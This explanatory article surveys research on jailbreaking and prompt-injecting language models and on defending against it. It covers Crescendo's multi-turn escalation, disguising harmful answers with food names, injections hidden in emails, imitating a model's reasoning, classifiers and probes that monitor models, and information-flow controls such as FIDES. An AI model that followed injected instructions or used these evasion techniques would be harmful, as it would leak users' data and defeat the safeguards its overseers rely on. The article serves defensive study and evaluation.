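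Someone with their own copy of a model can train it to stop refusing harmful requests. In *GRP-Obliteration*, Salem and his co-authors did this to 15 language models using a single training prompt. Microsoft notes, however, that safety training still meaningfully reduces harmful outputs in many real deployments.

### Defences that read the whole conversation

Before publishing, Russinovich and colleagues reported Crescendo to OpenAI, Google, Meta, Anthropic and Microsoft, and gave them three months to respond. One of the companies worked with the researchers to improve its filters. The researchers also released Crescendomation as part of PyRIT, Microsoft's free toolkit for testing AI systems, which lets others run the attack on new models. *MT-JailBench* includes Crescendo among its standard attacks.

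The researchers tested two defences that wrap every user message in a reminder to behave ethically. Both made the attack less successful on some of the harder tasks, but had little effect on others, including political misinformation. Giving Crescendomation more turns and retries restored some of the attack's success. The researchers also suggest using the tool to generate conversations for safety training, so that models learn to refuse harmful requests that are approached gradually as well as those made bluntly at the start.

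In July 2025, Russinovich and Salem wrote that they knew of no defences against multi-turn jailbreaks apart from output filters. These filters check what the model writes, however polite the user's messages were, but they can miss a disguised harmful answer, such as one that replaces the names of chemicals with the names of foods.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at Anthropic that defends against multi-turn jailbreaks by evaluating each reply together with the conversation that led to it. A probe that takes little compute monitors the model's internal activity during every exchange and passes about 5.5% of traffic to a stronger classifier. The system then combines the two scores to decide whether to block the reply. Testers spent about 1,700 hours on roughly 198,000 attempts to break it. They found one serious weakness, defined as an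 attack that got detailed answers to more than five of eight test questions, and no attack that worked on all eight. In a trial on real traffic, the system flagged only 0.05% of queries.

That is a much stronger result than any the 2024 paper reported for a defence. But it covers only questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, where the line between harmful and harmless answers is fairly clear. Crescendo did especially well on misinformation, and Russinovich and colleagues expect filters to struggle there. A persuasive article with a false conclusion can look much like an ordinary opinion piece.

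A company can also look for misuse after the model has replied. In *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment*, Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026) have Anthropic's Claude assess the safety of the conversation right after each response. On Claude Fable 5, this flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier labeled potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones, with a false-positive rate of 1%. Mistaken flags are easier to tolerate in a system that ranks conversations for human review than in one that blocks replies.

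### How current models hold up

Results from 2026 vary widely between AI companies. In *No AI model is fully resistant to bioweapon queries, Cisco found*, Constantin (2026) reports that Cisco researchers got past the safety filters of major chatbots within five turns, with success rates of up to 88%. The same month, the research group FAR.AI tested four leading models under identical conditions for *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026). It broke the safeguards of Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro for under $300 each, but did not break those of Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol.

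The security company Gray Swan tests models with both single-turn and multi-turn jailbreaks. In November 2026, Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* put the chance of getting help with chemical weapons in one attempt at 1.4% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% for Gemini 4 Neon. Both rates are much lower than Crescendo's 56.2% on GPT-4, although the tasks and attacks are different. But if attempts were independent, an attacker who made ten would succeed at least once about 13% of the time against GPT-6.2 Astra and 44% of the time against Gemini 4 Neon.

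A company could get a low score by making its model refuse too much. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) therefore introduces an index that measures whether models answer harmless requests and whether they refuse harmful ones, including under common adversarial techniques.

It is also hard to tell how much of the improvement comes from safety training. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* describes a combination of model alignment, safeguards that block replies, and monitoring. *MT-JailBench* cautions that its results for commercial models may reflect such safeguards as well as the model itself, so much of GPT-5's better score against Crescendo could come from the classifiers around it.

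## Prompt injection and whether protection should come from the model or the system

In *The Price of Intelligence* (ACM Queue, 2025), Russinovich, Salem, Zanella-Béguelin and Yonatan Zunger argue that hallucination, prompt injection and jailbreaks will probably affect any language model, present or future, and that developers should therefore layer several defences.

Hallucination follows from how a model writes, since a false sentence can be as likely as a true one. In *Mr. Brokebot*, a talk that summarises the article, Crouch (2025) notes that larger models tend to hallucinate less, but a company that relies on the answers still needs some way to check them. Jailbreaks are possible because safety training leaves a model's knowledge in place.

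Prompt injection instead arises because an agent's model receives the developer's instructions, the user's request and a stranger's email as one stream of text. Developers put markers around each part, but the model learns what the markers mean only through training, and nothing in its design prevents it from following instructions in the email.

An inherent weakness can still be rare. The practical dispute is about how rare training and filters can make it, and what drawbacks the alternatives have.

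### The case for better models and detectors

Developers can train a model to rank instructions by source, so that it obeys the developer over the user and ignores instructions in emails. They can also run an injection detector before the model acts. Neither measure takes tools away from the agent, so it can still attempt every task.

This works well on standard tests. In several agent benchmarks, at most 0.2% of attacks succeeded against GPT-5, and under 5% succeeded against Meta SecAlign, a model trained specifically to resist prompt injection. But most such benchmarks use 100 to 1,000 attacks built from fixed templates, which a model can learn to recognise.

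A defender therefore needs to know whether a fix also stops reworded attacks. In 2023 Salem worked on Maatphor, a tool that tests this by automatically generating variants of a known injection. In LLMail-Inject, which he helped organise, people wrote the attacks.

### A contest with 839 attackers

The contest simulated an assistant that reads a user's email. Participants wrote an email meant to make the assistant send a message the user hadn't asked for. At the hardest of four levels, the message also had to contain a confidential profit forecast from another email. Participants couldn't see the assistant's replies, but they knew which defences it had, and the organisers told them which parts of each attempt had worked.

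The first phase ran from December 2024 to February 2025. In March and April the organisers ran a second phase with stronger defences, including a filter that blocked close copies of earlier attacks. The 839 participants made 461,640 submissions in total, of which 208,095 were distinct.

Abdelnabi and colleagues compared the defences by the share of teams that eventually beat each one. These are the first-phase results for the hardest level, with GPT-4o-mini as the assistant:

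| Defence | How it works | Teams that beat it |
|---|---|---|
| Text classifier | Looks for text that resembles an injection | 60% |
| Spotlighting | Marks the email's text and tells the model not to obey it | 53% |
| TaskTracker | Checks whether reading the email shifts the model's internal activity away from the user's task | 44% |
| LLM judge | Asks another language model whether the email contains an injection | 32% |
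| All of them | The attack must get past every defence | 17% |

Across all levels, the teams that beat the judge needed 506 attempts on average before their first success, compared with 89 for those that beat the text classifier. Ordinary work emails are full of instructions, so a classifier that looks only at the text has trouble telling a colleague's request from an attack. The judge was better at this but cost much more to run.

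Combining defences helped, partly because disguising an attack to evade detection tends to make it less effective. In the first phase, 19% of the submissions that the detectors caught would have made the assistant send an email, compared with 4% of those they missed. Fewer than 1% of all submissions succeeded completely. In the second phase, nobody beat the full set of defences on GPT-4o-mini. However, that phase used only the two simpler levels, and so many things changed at once that it is impossible to tell which change mattered most.

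The contest was in some ways harder on the defences than real attacks would be. Participants could fail hundreds of times without penalty and got feedback on every attempt, which a stranger emailing a company usually doesn't get. But a real attacker can send the same email to thousands of people and needs only one of their assistants to follow its instructions.

After the contest, the researchers replayed the human-written attacks on other models without the outside detectors. GPT-4o made the unauthorised call in 58% of cases, Meta SecAlign in 32%, and GPT-5, with its reasoning set to high, in 22.8%. GPT-5 had looked almost immune on the older benchmarks.

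The newest results show real progress. The researchers had GPT-5.4 write 500 new attacks based on techniques from the contest, and 18% worked on GPT-5.4-mini and 2% on GPT-5.2. Nobody revised the attacks that failed, though a determined attacker would.

### Why models obey the wrong text

A model might ignore a command in an email because it identifies the text as only an email, or because the command resembles attacks it was trained on. Only the first mechanism would protect it from a new kind of attack. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) tried to find out which one is at work in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, presented at the ICML machine learning conference in July.

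The researchers trained probes to read from a model's internal activity whether it was treating a piece of text as coming from the user, from a tool, or from its own reasoning. Every training passage appeared with each kind of marker, so the probes could learn only the markers' effect. The researchers then marked ordinary user messages as tool output. The probes still gave a probability of 76–88% that the text came from the user, because it sounded like a user. If the model had gone by the markers, the probes should have classified the messages as tool output.

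This confusion also predicted whether attacks worked. In 1,000 attempts to make an agent upload a secret file, the researchers kept the command the same and varied only the text around it. The success rate rose from 2% when the command was least like a user's, as measured by the probes, to 70% when it was most like a user's.

In another of their agent tests, ordinary injections had success rates of 0–2% on every model but one. Adding text that imitated the model's own reasoning raised the rates to 56–70%. In a similar test with chatbots, rewriting the imitation in a different style while keeping the same argument cut its success rate from 61% to 10%. The attack's success seems to have depended on style, since absurd arguments worked about as well as plausible ones.

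This is the best evidence for the view in *The Price of Intelligence*, at least for the models the researchers tested. They used the probes on only four mid-sized open models, and the newest model they attacked was GPT-5, which has had several successors. According to an MIT Technology Review report quoted in Slashdot's *A Fundamental Flaw Leaves LLMs Strikingly Vulnerable To Attack*, Ye and Cui have since seen similar results with models from Anthropic, Alibaba and DeepSeek, and Ye thinks there is "a real probability" that the problem is unsolvable. In their paper, they leave this more open and ask how model design and training could separate the sources cleanly. Schneier on Security's *Why AI Keeps Falling for Prompt Injection Attacks* (2026) also limits its claim to today's models, arguing that vendors can block each technique once they know of it, but that general safeguards are impossible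 without new approaches.

### From labelled data to FIDES

If a model can't reliably identify who wrote each piece of text, the software around it can track this instead. Computer scientists have studied this approach, called information-flow control, since the 1970s. Salem co-wrote *Rethinking Privacy in ML Pipelines from an Information Flow Control Perspective* (2023), which applied it to training. Companies usually know who may read each of their documents, but a model trained on all of them can reveal one person's documents to another. To limit such leaks, information-flow control uses the companies' access rules, whereas differential privacy adds noise.

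The method becomes too strict with language models. If a model reads twenty documents and one is secret, the method treats the answer as secret, even if that document didn't affect it. In 2024, Siddiqui, Salem and colleagues proposed a more permissive analysis. It looks for the documents that influenced the answer, has the model answer again using only those, and labels the new answer accordingly. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* notes that FIDES could use this analysis, but leaves it out for simplicity.

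FIDES gives every piece of data two labels. One records whether the data is trusted, and the other lists who may read it. When the agent produces something new from two sources x and y, the labels combine:

- the result is trusted only if x and y are both trusted
- readers(result) = readers(x) ∩ readers(y)

If Ann, Bob and Carol may read one document, and Bob, Carol and Dan may read another, only Bob and Carol may read a summary of both. The conversation also has a label, which combines the labels of everything the model has read so far. A single untrusted email therefore makes the whole conversation untrusted.

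Before each tool call, ordinary program code compares the labels with a policy for that tool. A payment tool might require a trusted conversation. A common policy for tools that send data is:

allow if the conversation is trusted, or if recipients ⊆ readers(data)

The model has no say in this check, so persuading the model doesn't help an attacker get past it.

With these rules alone, an agent could do very little after opening its first email. FIDES therefore hides untrusted text from the main model, which decides what to do next. The software stores the email and gives the main model a placeholder, which the model can pass to other tools without reading the contents. If the user wants a summary, a second language model with no tools reads the email and writes one, and the software replaces that with a placeholder too. The main model can also send the second model a yes-or-no question, such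 as whether the email requests a meeting. An attacker might make the answer wrong, but can't use it to pass new instructions to the main model, because it can only be yes or no.

Suppose that Jane's agent receives an email from a stranger, with a hidden instruction to send him the company's salary file. Jane then asks the agent to send the file to Omar, her new accountant. So far only Jane and her manager Tom may read it. What happens depends on what the main model has read:

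| What the main model has read | Call it proposes | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Only a placeholder for the email | Send the file to Omar | Allowed, because the conversation is trusted |
| The email itself | Send the file to the stranger | Blocked |
| The email itself | Send the file to Tom | Allowed, because Tom may already read it |
| The email itself | Send the file to Omar | Blocked, although Jane asked for it |

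The last row shows a drawback of the method. Once the main model has read the stranger's email, FIDES can't determine whether the idea of writing to Omar came from Jane or the email, so it has to refuse or ask her.

### What FIDES stops, and what it costs

The researchers tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 user tasks and 36 injection tasks in simulated office, travel, banking and Slack environments. On GPT-4o, 152 injections succeeded against an ordinary agent and none succeeded against FIDES. When FIDES ran without its policy checks, 21 succeeded because the main model sometimes opened the hidden text and continued working.

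AgentDojo has no security labels, so the researchers got the zero result with labels they added themselves. They marked as untrusted every field that at least one of the benchmark's attacks used. A company has no such list of where attacks will come from. The result shows that the checks work when the labels are right, but not how often a company would label its data correctly.

The share of user tasks that each agent completed with GPT-4o, when nobody was attacking it, was:

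| Agent | Office | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% |
| Labels and checks, nothing hidden | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| FIDES | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% |

Averaged over the four environments, FIDES completed 50% of tasks, compared with 42% for the agent that only had checks and well below the 84% for the agent without protection. The paper also reports a much smaller loss of 6.3%, but that figure comes from the stronger o1 model with the policy checks switched off, so it measures only how much hiding text reduces task completion.

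Some of the loss was due to GPT-4o, which mixed up placeholders or opened text it didn't need. A better model reduces this loss. FIDES completed 41% of the travel tasks with GPT-4o and 68% with o1. But many of the banking tasks failed because FIDES blocked them, as it was designed to. These tasks required the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it, which is also what an attacker wants. If the file is untrusted, no improvement in the main model will make such a task safe.

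The researchers proved that their method can enforce a property called explicit secrecy, which means secret data doesn't flow directly to anyone who shouldn't have it. The proof doesn't cover what an outsider can infer from the agent's choices. If an agent emails a clinic only when a test result is positive, an outsider who knows this and sees that an email was sent can infer the result without reading it. An injection can still corrupt text without triggering a forbidden action, for example by making the second model write a false summary that the agent then sends to Jane's manager.

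### Fewer interruptions, and first products

Deployed agents often ask a person to approve risky actions. Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, therefore argue that the usual comparison is unfair to information-flow control, because a task counts as failed if the protected agent would have needed approval, while the unprotected agent can act without asking anyone. The team, which includes several of Salem's co-authors on FIDES, proposes counting the approvals an agent needs for the tasks it completes. Even basic information-flow control cut approvals on AgentDojo by up to a third without reducing the number of completed tasks.

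Their agent, Prudentia, builds on FIDES and tells the main model about the labels and policies so it can plan around them. It completed up to 9% more tasks than FIDES without human help and cut approvals by a factor of up to 1.9. It can also ask the user to vouch for a whole email. If a harmless email lists ten tasks, the user approves once instead of ten times. But a user who vouches for an email without noticing a hidden instruction removes the protection, so this works only if users read what they approve.

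Microsoft has started adding the method to its products. Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) announced in May that FIDES was available as an experimental feature of Agent Framework, its toolkit for building agents. Microsoft's *Information-flow control* describes an experimental version for GitHub's command-line coding assistant, with policies for only some tools so far. GitHub's server can now label material from public code repositories as untrusted and from private ones as trusted. This stops a known attack in which a stranger uses a bug report to instruct an agent to copy private code into a public comment. It wouldn't stop an attacker who can already write to the private repository.

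The labels can also prevent accidents. In one of Microsoft's examples, Alex asks an agent to answer his email. Priya has sent him unpublished sales figures, and Marco, who isn't allowed to see them yet, has asked about sales. Once the agent has read both emails, only Alex may read what it writes, so it can't send Marco the figures.

To connect a new server through Microsoft's experimental gateway, a developer must describe each tool's output, write a function that passes labels through it, and write or choose a policy. The Agent Framework version treats data from an unlabelled tool as trusted and public, so forgetting a label silently removes the protection. Microsoft is asking developers whether the default should be stricter. In their survey *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, Zhou and Zhang (2026) list accurate labels and reliable records of where data came from among the things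 such systems depend on.

A language model can do some of this work. In *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025), a model drafts a policy for each task and updates it as the agent learns more. A separate program checks each update, and any that would let the agent do more than before needs approval. On AgentDojo, only 6% of updates needed approval, and the attack success rate fell from 39.9% to 1.0% while the agent remained about as useful. Progent requires less work from developers than FIDES, though a few attacks still succeeded.

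None of these systems removes the need for better models. Information-flow control doesn't stop a model from hallucinating, and FIDES assumes that the user is trustworthy. If Jane herself uses Crescendo to get instructions for a weapon, every message comes from a trusted source and the agent may never call a tool, so FIDES has nothing to block.
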